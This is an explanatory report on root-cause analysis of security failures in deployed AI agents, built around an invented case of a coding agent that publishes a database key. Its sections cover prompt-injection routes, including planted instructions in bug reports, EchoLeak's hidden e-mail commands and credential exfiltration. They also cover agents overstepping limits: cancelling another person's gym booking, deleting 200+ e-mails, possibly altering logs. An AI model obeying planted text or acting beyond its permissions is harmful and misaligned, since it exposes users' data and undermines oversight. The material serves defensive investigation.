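# Root-cause analysis of security failures in deployed AI systems

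## What a root cause is, and what a deployed AI system consists of

Root-cause analysis is a method of investigating a failure by working back to the conditions that allowed it, so that people can change those conditions and prevent the failure from recurring. Aviation authorities, hospitals, factories and nuclear plants use it, as do computer-security teams after break-ins. Investigators have only recently had reason to apply it to artificial intelligence on any scale. An AI system that only answers questions can mislead people, but a person still has to act on the answer. Many current systems hold passwords, install software, delete files and send payments themselves, so a mistake or an attack can do damage before anyone reads the output.

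This section introduces its vocabulary with an invented case. A small firm sells appointment software to dental practices. One Friday, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the firm's client library, the code that practices install on their own computers, and to publish the corrected version. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. This one can edit files, run commands and upload software. As asked, it fixes the bug, runs the tests, which pass, and publishes the new version by uploading the project folder to a public site. The folder includes a settings file containing the secret key to the firm's customer database, because the tests use the key. Within an hour, a stranger finds the key. Over the weekend he copies the records of 4,000 patients, and the firm learns of it on Monday.

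The harm is the loss of the patient records. The trigger, the event that started the failure, is the agent's upload. A root cause is a condition that someone could have changed and whose removal would have prevented the harm. This case has two clear ones. The firm kept a working key in a folder it published from, and the key opened the real database, although the tests would have run just as well on twenty made-up patients. Fixing either one would have kept the patient records from the stranger. A contributing factor makes the harm more likely or worse but isn't necessary for it. Here, nobody at the firm read the database's alerts at weekends, so the copying went on for two days when it might have stopped after an hour or two.

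Which conditions count as root causes depends on how the investigator describes the harm. If the firm records the harm as "our key became public", the real database is no longer a root cause, since a key to a test database would have become public too. Other conditions are hard to classify however the harm is described. For example, the firm let the agent publish without a person's approval. Even if it had required approval, the developer might not have opened the list of files on a Friday afternoon and noticed the settings file. An investigator who lists the missing approval as a root cause is predicting what the developer would have done, and needs evidence for that prediction, such as how often the firm's reviewers have caught similar mistakes before.

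### Why "the agent made a mistake" is not enough

Safety engineers have long required that a root cause be a condition someone could have changed. In *Root Cause Analysis For Beginners*, Rooney and Vanden Heuvel (2004) acknowledge that the definition is disputed and define root causes as specific underlying causes that investigators can reasonably identify, that management can fix, and for which investigators can write effective recommendations. In their example, a plant worker told to close valve A closes valve B instead. "Operator error" describes this correctly, but it leads to retraining and reminders to pay attention, which prevent little. Asking whether the valves were clearly labeled or the procedure was confusing leads to something management can fix.

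"Agent error" has the same defect. The advice that follows from it would be to add a line to the agent's instructions about taking care with secrets. That may help somewhat, but the key stays in the folder, where the next model or hurried employee could find it. Rooney and Vanden Heuvel also don't accept severe weather as the root cause of a late delivery, because no manager controls the weather. For a dental-software firm, a language model's occasional misjudgements are a little like weather. The firm can switch to a better model, but it cannot buy one that never errs. The company that trained the model has more control over its behaviour, so the same misjudgement may well be a root cause in that company's own investigation.

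Distinguishing triggers from root causes is most useful to an organisation with many failures to compare. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of the company's written reviews of ordinary outages from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages, and new configuration releases another 31%. The root cause was software in 41% of outages, a failure of the development process in 20%, and complex system behaviour in 17%. Google cannot stop releasing software, so knowing only the triggers would have given its engineers little to fix.

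Some investigators would drop the term "root cause". *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a Belfer Center workshop report on what cybersecurity can learn from aviation, argues for using only the term "contributing factors", reasoning that aviation has removed its single points of failure and no accident there has one root cause. The disagreement is smaller if a failure can have several root causes. The report acknowledges that correcting any single factor might, in some cases, have prevented the outcome, and such a factor is a root cause under the definition above. The objection still applies to investigations that stop at the first cause they find.

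It also affects statistics. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reported incidents in which agents did harm or served an attacker, and gave each a single root-cause label. Where a report named several causes, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule is sensible for counting, but under it the dental firm's case would probably be labelled "unchecked authority", which covers high-impact actions that a human process would have held back for confirmation, and the key in the folder would not appear in the table. Their term "hazard", meaning the part of the environment blamed in a report, is closer to what a repair team needs, and in this case it refers to the settings file.

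### The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a model together with the software, tools, credentials, data and infrastructure through which it acts, whether for customers or inside a company. When the developer typed her request, the harness, which is the software around the model, sent it to the model along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returned the name of a tool and the details of the call. The harness ran the tool, sent the output back to the model, and repeated the cycle until the model returned a message that the work was finished. The model produced only text, so any change in the world came from the harness running a call on some machine, with credentials that someone had made available to it.

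| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text and picks the next action | The company that trained it; the deploying firm picks the model and often the version |
| Harness | Passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls | The vendor of the agent product or the firm's own engineers; the user often sets which actions need approval |
| Tools | Run commands, query databases, send mail | The harness vendor, the firm or an outside publisher |
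| Credentials | Prove the right to use a service | The firm, or the employee whose login the agent borrows |
| Third-party components | Supply code on which the other parts run | Their maintainers, many of them volunteers; the firm chooses what to install |
| Runtime | Hosts the harness and its commands, on a laptop, a server or a rented cloud machine | The developer, the firm's infrastructure team or the agent vendor |
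| Monitoring | Records actions and raises alerts | Several parties, each with part of the record |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives a longer list of ten components, sorted by function, which includes the agent's memory and the channel through which people approve or take over its work. An investigator also needs the column on control, because a condition can be repaired only if someone involved in the investigation can change it. In the dental case, the firm controls the folder and the database, the agent's vendor controls the harness, and the operator of the public site holds the log that shows who downloaded the package.

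*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting such incidents, points out that a failure can arise from the way components interact even when each one behaves as intended. In the dental case, for example, the site accepted a valid upload, the database accepted a valid key, and the agent completed its task. The paper also relays an argument from systems-security researchers that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the important rules in the software around it. Someone who accepts that argument will spend less time on why the model chose the upload and more on why nothing outside the model stopped it.

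### Access: who may do what

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. The stranger passed authentication because he held the key, and the database then let him read everything because the key gave him that right. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. Many services issue tokens, which are strings of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. A token has a scope, the list of actions it permits, and a lifetime, after which the service rejects it. A token that could read only test records, or that expired on Friday at six, would have been much less useful to the stranger.

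Least privilege means giving each program or person only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Agents make this harder because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps a task will take, and the easy solution is to give the agent all the access of the employee it works for. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want incident reports to record the identity behind each tool call: whether the agent was acting for a particular user with that user's permissions, or under its own identity. They also distinguish the tools an agent could use from those it did use.

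### Code and text from outside

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from registries, which are public sites where anyone with an account can publish. The dental firm's library is one such package. Packages depend on other packages, so one installation can bring in code from hundreds of strangers. An organisation's software supply chain is all the packages, build systems, registries and accounts that produce the software it runs. A malicious change to any part of the chain can reach every firm downstream.

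The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools that other parties publish. The publisher supplies a description of each tool, which the harness passes to the model to guide when it calls the tool. A firm that connects an agent to an outside tool thus adds another party's code and text to its system, and the publisher may be able to change both later.

Text matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the web page it is summarising through the same channel, which, as Qi and colleagues describe, blurs the line between data and instructions. An e-mail, a bug report or a tool description can carry a planted instruction.

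A sandbox is an environment intended to isolate a program from other systems. If it shares a network service with machines outside it, it is isolated only as far as that service is secure, so investigators have to establish what a program inside could actually reach.

### Trust assumptions

A trust assumption is something a design relies on without checking it each time. Two of the dental firm's trust assumptions failed. Its release process relied on the project folder containing no secrets when it was published, and its database relied on only the firm's own software having the key. Scanning the package before upload would have replaced the first assumption with a check, and accepting database connections only from the firm's own machines would have done the same for the second.

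The folder assumption may have held for years. Suppose the developer who used to make the releases knew about the settings file and always left it out by hand, but no document recorded this. The agent had no way to learn the habit, so the firm removed a safeguard when it gave the agent the task. Checking every assumption at every step would make a system slow and expensive, so the investigator's job is to find the assumptions on which the harm depended and ask how much time and money checking them would have taken.

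### The four steps of an analysis

Rooney and Vanden Heuvel divide the work into four steps, which carry over to AI systems in general form. Investigators first collect data, which takes most of the time. For the dental firm, the data are the agent's transcript, the package as published, the registry's upload record and the database log. Investigators then chart the causal factors, drawing the events in sequence with the conditions around each one. They should start the chart as soon as they have the first facts, because its gaps show what to look for next, such as whether the settings file was already in last month's release.

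After charting the event, investigators look for root causes by asking why each causal factor existed. A causal factor is a contributor whose removal would have prevented the event or reduced its severity. Fault trees and other techniques help organise this questioning. Rooney and Vanden Heuvel give the example of a kitchen fire with four causal factors: a cook left hot oil unattended, an electric burner shorted out, the fire extinguisher was empty, and the cook threw water on burning grease. An investigation that stopped at the unattended pan would have left the extinguisher empty, along with any others in the building that were missing from the inspection list.

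Finally, the investigators write recommendations, and the organisation carries them out. Rooney and Vanden Heuvel say that if nobody implements the recommendations, the analysis is wasted effort and the investigators should expect the event to recur.

How far back to go is a matter of judgement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calls for analysis well beyond the immediate technical failure, including whether the firm used the system for something it was not designed to do. Its model is aviation, where investigators follow the chain of organisational decisions about maintenance and training. At the dental firm, investigators would go back to the manager's decision to let agents make releases, and ask what she knew about how releases worked.

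### Which failures count

This report covers failures in which a deployed AI system does harm, or lets someone else do it, through its access, its components or its actions, whether or not there is an attacker. If a customer's bug report in the dental case had contained a planted instruction to include the settings file, the trigger would have been a prompt injection, but both root causes would have been the same.

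The usual categories fit this range poorly. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that conventional security reporting presumes a malicious actor and a victim. That leaves out cases such as an agent publishing a key by accident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as any event involving an AI system that results in harm, which includes many events unrelated to access.

Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes 72 incidents that caused harm outside a laboratory or test. Of these, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products were prompt injections. The count includes only incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm, so it leaves out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, such as the theft of an AI company's keys when no agent is involved. Such thefts also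 belong in this report, and Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers much preferred phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to elaborate attacks on models.

Internal use counts as deployment too. Thirty of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues judged eligible for replication happened in vendors' own model-evaluation environments, with no customer involved.

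This report does not count wrong or biased answers alone as security failures. A chatbot that gives a patient bad advice about a toothache may do serious harm, but the remedy is to improve its answers. If the same chatbot acts on its error and cancels the patient's appointments, the case counts, because it raises the question of who gave the chatbot that power. Cases where an authorised user orders something dangerous are harder to classify. If the developer had told the agent to publish the whole folder, including the settings file, the agent would have been obeying a legitimate instruction, but the patients' records would still have been lost and the key would still have opened the real database. Pustozerova and colleagues note that such a case may or may not be a security incident, depending on which threats the designers set out to handle.

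## Choosing a method of causal analysis

Two teams can investigate the same failure with the same evidence and report different causes because they use methods that involve different questions. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) traces this to each technique's accident model, its assumptions about how accidents happen. The dental-software firm, whose coding agent published a working database key along with a bug fix, could choose among four established methods. Its staff could ask five whys in an afternoon, draw a fault tree, or list the barriers that should have stopped the loss. They could also bring in someone to lead a CAST analysis, which is based on systems theory and takes much more work.

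### Five whys

Investigators start from the harm, ask why it happened, and then ask why about each answer. They need only a few people who know the work. At the dental firm, the chain might run like this:

1. Why could the stranger copy the patient records? He had the key to the database.
2. Why did he have the key? The agent had published it on a public site with the client library.
3. Why was it in the library? The agent uploaded the whole project folder, including a settings file that contained the key.
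4. Why did the settings file contain a working key? The tests read the key from there.
5. Why did the tests need a working key? They ran against the real database, because nobody had set up another one.

The firm would conclude that it needs a test database with made-up patients, which is a good fix. But a different group might answer the second question with "nobody looked at the package before it went out". Asking why again would lead them to the missing approval step, and then to the manager's wish for faster releases. Both chains are true, but a single chain keeps only one answer at each step, so neither group would ask why the database accepted connections from any computer in the world.

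The five whys method suits small failures with one obvious line of events. *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, a 2025 case study from radiation oncology, reserves it for problems with linear cause and effect. The study adds a fishbone diagram, on which the team asks why separately for several categories of cause. *Enhancing operational efficiency through overall equipment efficiency optimization and Kaizen initiatives* (2025), a study of carton production, warns that five whys needs skilled facilitators and works poorly for many-sided problems.

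### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, investigators put the harm at the top, list the conditions that could produce it underneath, and mark how those conditions combine. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if every condition below it holds, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The investigators need someone who knows the system well enough to name the routes to the harm, including those nobody has taken yet.

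For the dental firm, the top event is a stranger getting a key to the patient database. An OR gate joins two routes to it. The agent might publish the key by accident, as it did that Friday, or it might follow an instruction planted in a customer's bug report, which it reads as part of its work, and send the key out. The second route needs four conditions at once: planted text reaches the agent, the agent obeys it, the agent can read the key, and the agent has some way to send data outside the firm.

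Suppose planted text reaches the agent in 10% of weeks and the agent obeys it in 5% of those weeks. The key is always in the folder and the outbound route is always open, so each of those conditions has a probability of 1. The chance of a leak in a given week is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The chance of getting through 52 weeks without a leak is 0.995⁵², about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance of at least one leak in a year.

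Because the four numbers are multiplied, setting any one of them to zero brings the result to zero. Reducing one of them helps less:

| Change | Chance of a leak per week | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 23% |
| A better model obeys half as often | 0.25% | 12% |
| A better model obeys a tenth as often | 0.05% | 2.6% |
| The firm moves the key out of the agent's reach | 0 | 0 |
| The firm closes every outbound route | 0 | 0 |
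| The firm keeps all planted text from the agent | 0 | 0 |

The firm can't reduce every branch to zero. Every model on sale sometimes obeys planted instructions, and keeping out all planted text would stop the agent from reading customers' bug reports. The outbound route is also hard to close, because the agent's job includes publishing to a public site, and data can be sent out that way. Moving the key is probably the easiest of these repairs, and it also prevents the accidental upload on the other side of the OR gate, which a better defence against planted text would not.

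The numbers are the weak part of this analysis because the firm would rarely know how often planted text reaches its agent. The yearly figure also assumes that one week's outcome doesn't affect the next. The risk is higher if an attacker tries repeatedly. If he sends ten different texts in each bad week, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. The weekly risk then rises to 4% and the yearly risk to about 88%. Multiplying the branches' probabilities also assumes that the branches fail independently, which is wrong if, for example, one mistaken setting opens two of them. The figures are still useful for comparing repairs, provided the firm treats them as estimates.

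Leveson (2026) argues more broadly in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that fault trees and similar tools are built on the assumption that accidents come from failed components, whereas many losses now occur when every part works as intended. An analyst who looked only for broken parts at the dental firm would have very little to draw, since the tests, the upload and the database login all worked. The tree above avoids this problem only because it includes a normal condition, "the agent can read the key". The gates in a fault tree can combine normal conditions as well as failures, but an analyst used to machinery may leave the normal ones out.

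### Barrier analysis

In barrier analysis, investigators list the defences that stood, or should have stood, between a danger and the people it could hurt, and find out what happened to each. The best-known illustration is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), each barrier is a slice with holes that open and close at random, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Reason separates active failures, the errors of people doing the work, from latent ones, such as poor design or management decisions, which can go unnoticed for years.

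At the dental firm, the list would include a scan of the package for secrets, a person's approval of the release, a limit on which machines could connect to the database, and database alerts. The firm had only the alerts, and nobody read them at weekends. The list quickly shows where the firm had no defence, which is easy to overlook when everyone is discussing what the agent did.

Investigators need an accurate list of the defences, and the official one may be wrong. An investigator working from the written procedures would miss a safeguard such as a previous developer's unrecorded habit of leaving out the settings file by hand.

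The Swiss cheese model can also mislead about attackers. It fairly describes the Friday upload, where the holes lined up by chance, but someone who plants instructions looks for the holes and tries again when a text fails. Adding a slice also doesn't always make a system safer. Leveson describes a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. An automatic protection system worked as designed and closed off the flare, the plant's exhaust-gas system, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Similarly, an approval prompt might make software less safe if it appears so often that people click through it even when it shows them something dangerous.

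### Control structures: STAMP and CAST

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is a theory of accidents that treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller relies on a process model, which is its picture of the current state of the process. Losses occur when the controls fail to keep the system within its safety constraints, often because a controller's process model is wrong and no feedback has corrected it. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the accident analysis method based on STAMP.

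The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* apply the method to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky. Nothing on the aircraft failed. The crew took off from a runway that was too short, believing they were on another. A report that stopped at pilot error would have left several other problems in place. The crew's chart did not match the taxi route, which construction had changed. The airline had received a notice about the airport by fax but had not included it in the crew's flight papers. One controller was handling both tower and radar, although head office had given spoken guidance that two people should do it. The airport had passed its last three federal inspections, and its managers took that to mean it was safe enough.

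In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) apply the five steps of CAST to a hospital model that chose patients for extra care. Investigators collect the basic facts, including the loss and the constraint that should have prevented it. They then draw the control structure, examine each controller's part in the loss, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and write an improvement programme. The model's developers had trained it to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it gave Black patients lower risk scores than their health warranted. The engineers, administrators and doctors all lacked feedback on how the model performed in use. Walsh and Schulker also warn that letting doctors make the final decision would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

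At the dental firm, the constraint is that only the firm's own software may read patient records. One of the controllers is the manager who let agents make releases. Suppose she pictured a release as fixing, testing and uploading, with no step for taking out the settings file. Nobody sent her a list of what each published package contained, so she would have had no feedback to correct that picture. It follows that before the firm gives an agent a job, someone should watch the person who does it now and write down every step. The other methods could easily miss this recommendation.

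The evidence that CAST finds more than other methods is encouraging but limited. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at the US nuclear regulator in which groups of two to five staff used CAST to analyse two real events. The participants noted that most of their findings were missing from the official investigations. But the method's instructor ran the trial, the ratings came from people he had just taught, and no comparison group spent the same hours on another method. Teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results, and the participants needed a facilitator. A firm with ten employees may not be able to spare that many people or have a facilitator.

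CAST also gives investigators little help with ranking its findings, so a long list of imperfect controllers can be accurate and still leave a manager unsure what to fix first. The method depends on being able to ask people why they acted as they did. In her analysis of Moerdijk, Leveson could not say why the designers had left the control system unable to help operators during a restart, because the official report gave no reason. Outside investigators of AI incidents often have only a company's own account, so they will face the same problem with most "why" questions.

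### The case against a single root cause

The physician Richard Cook argued that naming a root cause after an accident is a mistake, because serious failures in complex systems require several faults, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Leveson's lecture slides give the example of a ferry that capsized: a deckhand did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, and the captain was hurrying to leave. Which of these becomes "the" cause depends on where the investigator stops. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides call the habit of naming one cause "root cause seduction". They warn that it gives an illusion of control, and that organisations that fix symptoms have the same accident again.

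The safety researcher Sidney Dekker emphasises that hindsight makes the path to an accident look like a straight line with obvious places to turn off, although the people on it saw many possible paths and no particular reason to leave theirs. According to Cooke's summary in *Learning from Incidents* (2003), the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory treats accidents as unwanted but inevitable. Perrow attributes them to systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other too quickly for anyone to step in, so repairing individual parts may do little to prevent them.

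Cook's argument implies that an accident has several root causes rather than none, provided that someone could have changed each fault. Faults that are all necessary and only jointly sufficient form an AND gate, so removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Investigators still have to choose among them, because an organisation can't act on everything. They can reasonably consider what a repair costs and how many other failures it would prevent. Leveson notes that the events in an accident are usually unique to it, while systemic factors such as poor feedback or production pressure recur across an organisation or industry, so work on those factors has the broadest effect.

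Perrow's argument is harder to answer, because sometimes the complexity itself should be removed. But someone can change the complexity too, since the dental firm could stop letting agents publish. Cooke adds another reason not to be fatalistic, which is that many disasters followed smaller incidents that the organisation had ignored.

The critics are right that a firm investigating itself will tend to pick causes within its own organization, or within someone else's if it fears a lawsuit. If the agent's vendor had shipped a publishing tool that uploads every file in a folder by default, the dental firm could not change that default. It could still record the default as a cause and tell the vendor, which could change it.

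### Blameless review and when to stop

In a blameless review, investigators explain what people did without looking for someone to punish. This is partly practical, since a developer who expects to lose her job will not volunteer that she had seen the settings file before. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides advise assuming that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and finding out why their actions made sense at the time. Saying that the developer should have checked the package does not explain why she didn't. Perhaps the tests had passed and every earlier release had gone smoothly. Legal responsibility remains, but the slides leave blame to the courts.

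It is easy to write "agent error" in a report because the finding can't hurt an agent's career. The equivalent of a fair interview is to check whether anything in the text the model received before it chose the upload marked the settings file as secret. If nothing did, even a much better model might have uploaded the file.

Investigators can ask "why?" about every answer, so they need a rule for when to stop. *Utilizing process mining in quality management* suggests stopping when the team converges on a solution or when the answers reach the boundary of the system, such as the state of the national economy. For the dental firm, asking why the model chose to upload the whole folder quickly reaches that boundary, because only the model's developer can retrain it.

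Investigators who stop at the first condition someone can change often stop too early. Deleting the key from the folder repairs one project but leaves the firm's other folders unchanged. Going one step further and asking how keys get into project folders leads to a repair that covers them all. A reasonable rule is to stop on a branch when a named person can change the condition and further answers would no longer alter the recommendation. If the evidence runs out first, investigators should record an open question, because a guess written down as a cause is likely to become the basis for a repair.

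### Frameworks made for agents

The general methods do not list what can go wrong inside an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a checklist for this, based on the study of human error in fields such as aviation. System factors are choices made in development, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, excessive tool access or a web page with planted text. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and the term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does. When a condition fits more than one category, the paper recommends using the one that best points to a repair.

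Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Researchers reported the vulnerability, and Microsoft fixed it. Public information shows that Copilot's software did not filter the malicious text and that the attacker's e-mail was in an inbox Copilot could read. It does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations may call for different repairs, and choosing between them would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning records. Even those may not settle the question, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its action.

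Other researchers classify failures to compare them across incidents. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sort the failures in several recent agent incidents into model-level, system-level or both. In one case, which ABC News reported, an Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up a gym-class waitlist. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled the one belonging to the person at the front of the queue. Lu and Bengio list this as both a model-level failure, because the agent pursued the goal by unacceptable means, and a system-level failure of authorisation. They say the level marks the primary location of a failure, not its only cause. Anyone who counts incidents by a single label, as Wang and colleagues did, would have to discard one of the two descriptions.

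*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists nine failure classes, from prompt injection and memory poisoning to weak governance, and notes that one incident can involve several. In its constructed example, a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a project's reported issues. One issue contains planted instructions, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them out. Nobody notices for days. The usual label would be "prompt injection", which leads to better filtering or training. The paper adds three failures that this label leaves out: nothing limited the agent to the project's files, nobody had checked the origin of the tool server connected to the agent, and the logs did not link the reading of the credentials to the message that sent them out.

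These additions give the repair team much more to work with, but they are not equally good candidates for a root cause. Limiting the agent to the project's files would have kept the credentials from it, so the missing limit passes the test. Linked logs would have shortened the time before anyone noticed, so their absence is a contributing factor. The tool server is a doubtful candidate because the planted text came from a reported issue and nothing in the scenario suggests that the server was malicious. Checking its origin might have changed nothing. Chen and colleagues' classification also rests on one analyst's coding of 50 papers, with no second coder to measure agreement. A taxonomy is useful for suggesting conditions that an investigator might have missed. To find out whether a suggested condition produced the harm, investigators can rebuild the incident without it and see whether the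 harm still occurs, as a later section describes.

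## Collecting evidence and rebuilding the timeline

The dental-software firm has to collect some evidence before it starts repairs, because the repairs would destroy it. When staff read the weekend's database alerts on Monday morning, their first impulse is probably to clean up. If they deleted the package from the public site, deleted the leaked key, closed the coding agent's session and reinstalled the developer's laptop, they would have no copy of what the agent published, no usage history for the key and no transcript.

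### The order of work

Investigators of computer break-ins traditionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts that rule to AI systems and ranks nine kinds of evidence by how fast they disappear. The memory of the processors running the model ranks first, because the next request may overwrite it. The assembled context comes next. This is the full text the harness sent to the model for one step, including the standing instructions and any retrieved documents, and it usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Data in transit between the agent and its tools is nearly as short-lived, as is the harness's working memory. Logs, searchable document stores and saved records of the agent's actions last longer, though several of them keep changing. The model's weights and training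 data are the most stable.

The dental firm rents its model, so it can't reach the processors, the weights or the training data. It can reach most of what lies between, provided that someone switched logging on before that Friday. For such a firm the work has five steps:

1. Save whatever is about to disappear. The firm pauses the agent's session, copies the transcript, the harness settings and the package as published, and exports any log that overwrites itself. For each copy it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and notes who made the copy and when.
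2. Cut off access. The firm disables the key but doesn't delete it, because some services discard a key's history along with the key.
3. Correct the clocks, so that times from different machines fit on one scale.
4. Merge the logs into one sequence, noting the record behind each event.
5. Mark the gaps, and ask whoever holds the missing records to keep them.

Saving evidence and cutting off access can conflict. If the stranger is still copying patient records, the firm should disable the key at once, even though it may lose evidence such as the details of his open connection. The loss is usually small, since disabling the key doesn't erase the database log. Asking the agent what happened can do more damage to the evidence. If the developer asks in the same session, her question adds text to the agent's context, and some harnesses then condense the older text to make room.

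Requests to outsiders should also go out that Monday, because the provider may update or retire the model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that investigators have no reliable way to prove which model version, settings and stored documents were used to produce a given output. They acknowledge that they haven't tried their workflow on a body of real investigations.

They also argue that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the victim to get, because the provider holds it. This is true when someone has poisoned a model's training, which is one possible cause in their example of a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. It is much less true for the dental firm, which can get the settings file, the package and the database log itself. In 44 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued,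 the agent acted on the wrong target or took a high-impact step that nobody had to confirm. The deploying firm's records would probably explain most of these incidents.

### The records, and what goes missing without them

| Record | What investigators learn from it | What they lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and settings | Which model chose the action | A rerun may use a different model, so its result means little |
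| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Which rules the agent had | They can't tell a missing rule from a broken one |
| Harness version and settings | Which tools were on and which actions needed approval | They can't tell whether someone approved the upload |
| Conversation and assembled context | What the model had in front of it when it chose | They can't tell whether a planted instruction, or a warning, reached the model |
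| Tool calls and outputs | The exact commands and results | They have only the agent's summary of its work |
| Agent memory and retrieved documents | Text from earlier sessions or outside sources | They miss an instruction that someone planted weeks before |
| Credential use | Which key opened which service, when and from where | They can't measure the damage or list the keys to replace |
| Package cache (local copies of installed packages) | The exact code that ran | If the registry has removed a malicious version, they may find no copy |
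| Network traffic | Where data went and how much | They can't rule out a second theft |

The conversation that a user sees may differ from what the model received. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open agent system, whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. The assistant condensed its context, lost the instruction and deleted more than 200 e-mails. An investigator with only the user's copy of the chat would see a clear instruction and conclude that the agent had ignored it, unless she could also check the context the model received and find the instruction missing.

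Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of 17 elements for security incident reports. Unlike the table, it includes the model's reasoning text, every message between agents, and both the autonomy the designers intended and the autonomy the agent had in practice. The two levels of autonomy can differ, for example when a firm designs its agent to wait for approval but a developer switches approvals off. Messages between agents can be important evidence. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But the list omits the model's name and version, so an investigator who collected everything on it could have a complete transcript without knowing which model produced it.

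Complete records are also dangerous to keep. The agent read the settings file, so the dental firm's transcript contains the database key, and anyone who gets the transcript gets the key. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs. An agent that can write to the developer's laptop can edit a transcript stored there, so the harness should copy the transcript, as it is recorded, to a machine the agent can't write to.

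### Putting events on one clock

Suppose the firm has three records of Friday afternoon. The agent's transcript uses the developer's laptop clock, the public site's upload record uses UTC (the international reference time), and the database log uses local time, an hour ahead of UTC. According to the transcript, the agent started its tests at 15:44:30. The database log shows a login with the key at 15:37:27 from an unrecognised address. It looks as though someone was using the key seven minutes before the agent accessed it, in which case the upload may not have been the leak.

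The upload appears in two of the records, so the firm can use it to compare their clocks. The transcript puts the upload at 15:52:15 and the site puts it at 14:45:10 UTC, which is 15:45:10 local time, so the laptop's clock is 7 minutes and 5 seconds fast. With that correction, the tests started at 15:37:25, two seconds before the login. The login was almost certainly the agent's own test run, and the developer can confirm that the address is her home connection. The correction is accurate only to within a few seconds because the upload took time. The firm should check it against a second shared event, because clocks drift, and should check the database's clock in the same way.

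| Corrected time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 15:37 | The agent runs the tests, which log in to the database | Transcript and database log |
| Fri 15:45 | The agent uploads the package | Transcript and upload record |
| Fri 15:45–16:31 | A stranger downloads the package and finds the key | Gap: the site's operator holds the download log |
| Fri 16:31 | Someone logs in with the key from a new address | Database log only |
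| Fri evening to Sun | The same address copies 4,000 patient records | Database log only |
| Mon 09:05 | The firm disables the key | Database log and the manager's notes |

The download is an inference. If last month's release already contained the settings file, the stranger might have found the key there, in which case the agent's upload was not the trigger. Writing "gap" in that row keeps the guess out of the findings until the download log arrives.

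People fill gaps in the evidence without noticing, and language models that read logs for them fill them too. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two models as log readers on 64 cases from a simulated bank. The agents in those cases had cited the inputs behind their actions with short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table matched each label to a document. In 28 cases, nobody could identify the cited source without the table. Sonnet, one of the two models, still named a source in 26 of those cases when given the logs without the table.

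The source was correct in 22 of those 26 cases, so a reviewer who checked only for right answers would have been fairly satisfied, although the records Sonnet had could not support any of the 26. Both readers did better with the table, but renaming the labels did not reliably help. The study covers one simulated bank and two readers, so the error rate may not carry over to other logs. But keeping the table that ties identifiers to records takes very little effort. A firm that uses a model to read its logs should also make clear that "the records don't show this" is an acceptable answer.

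### Whose action was it?

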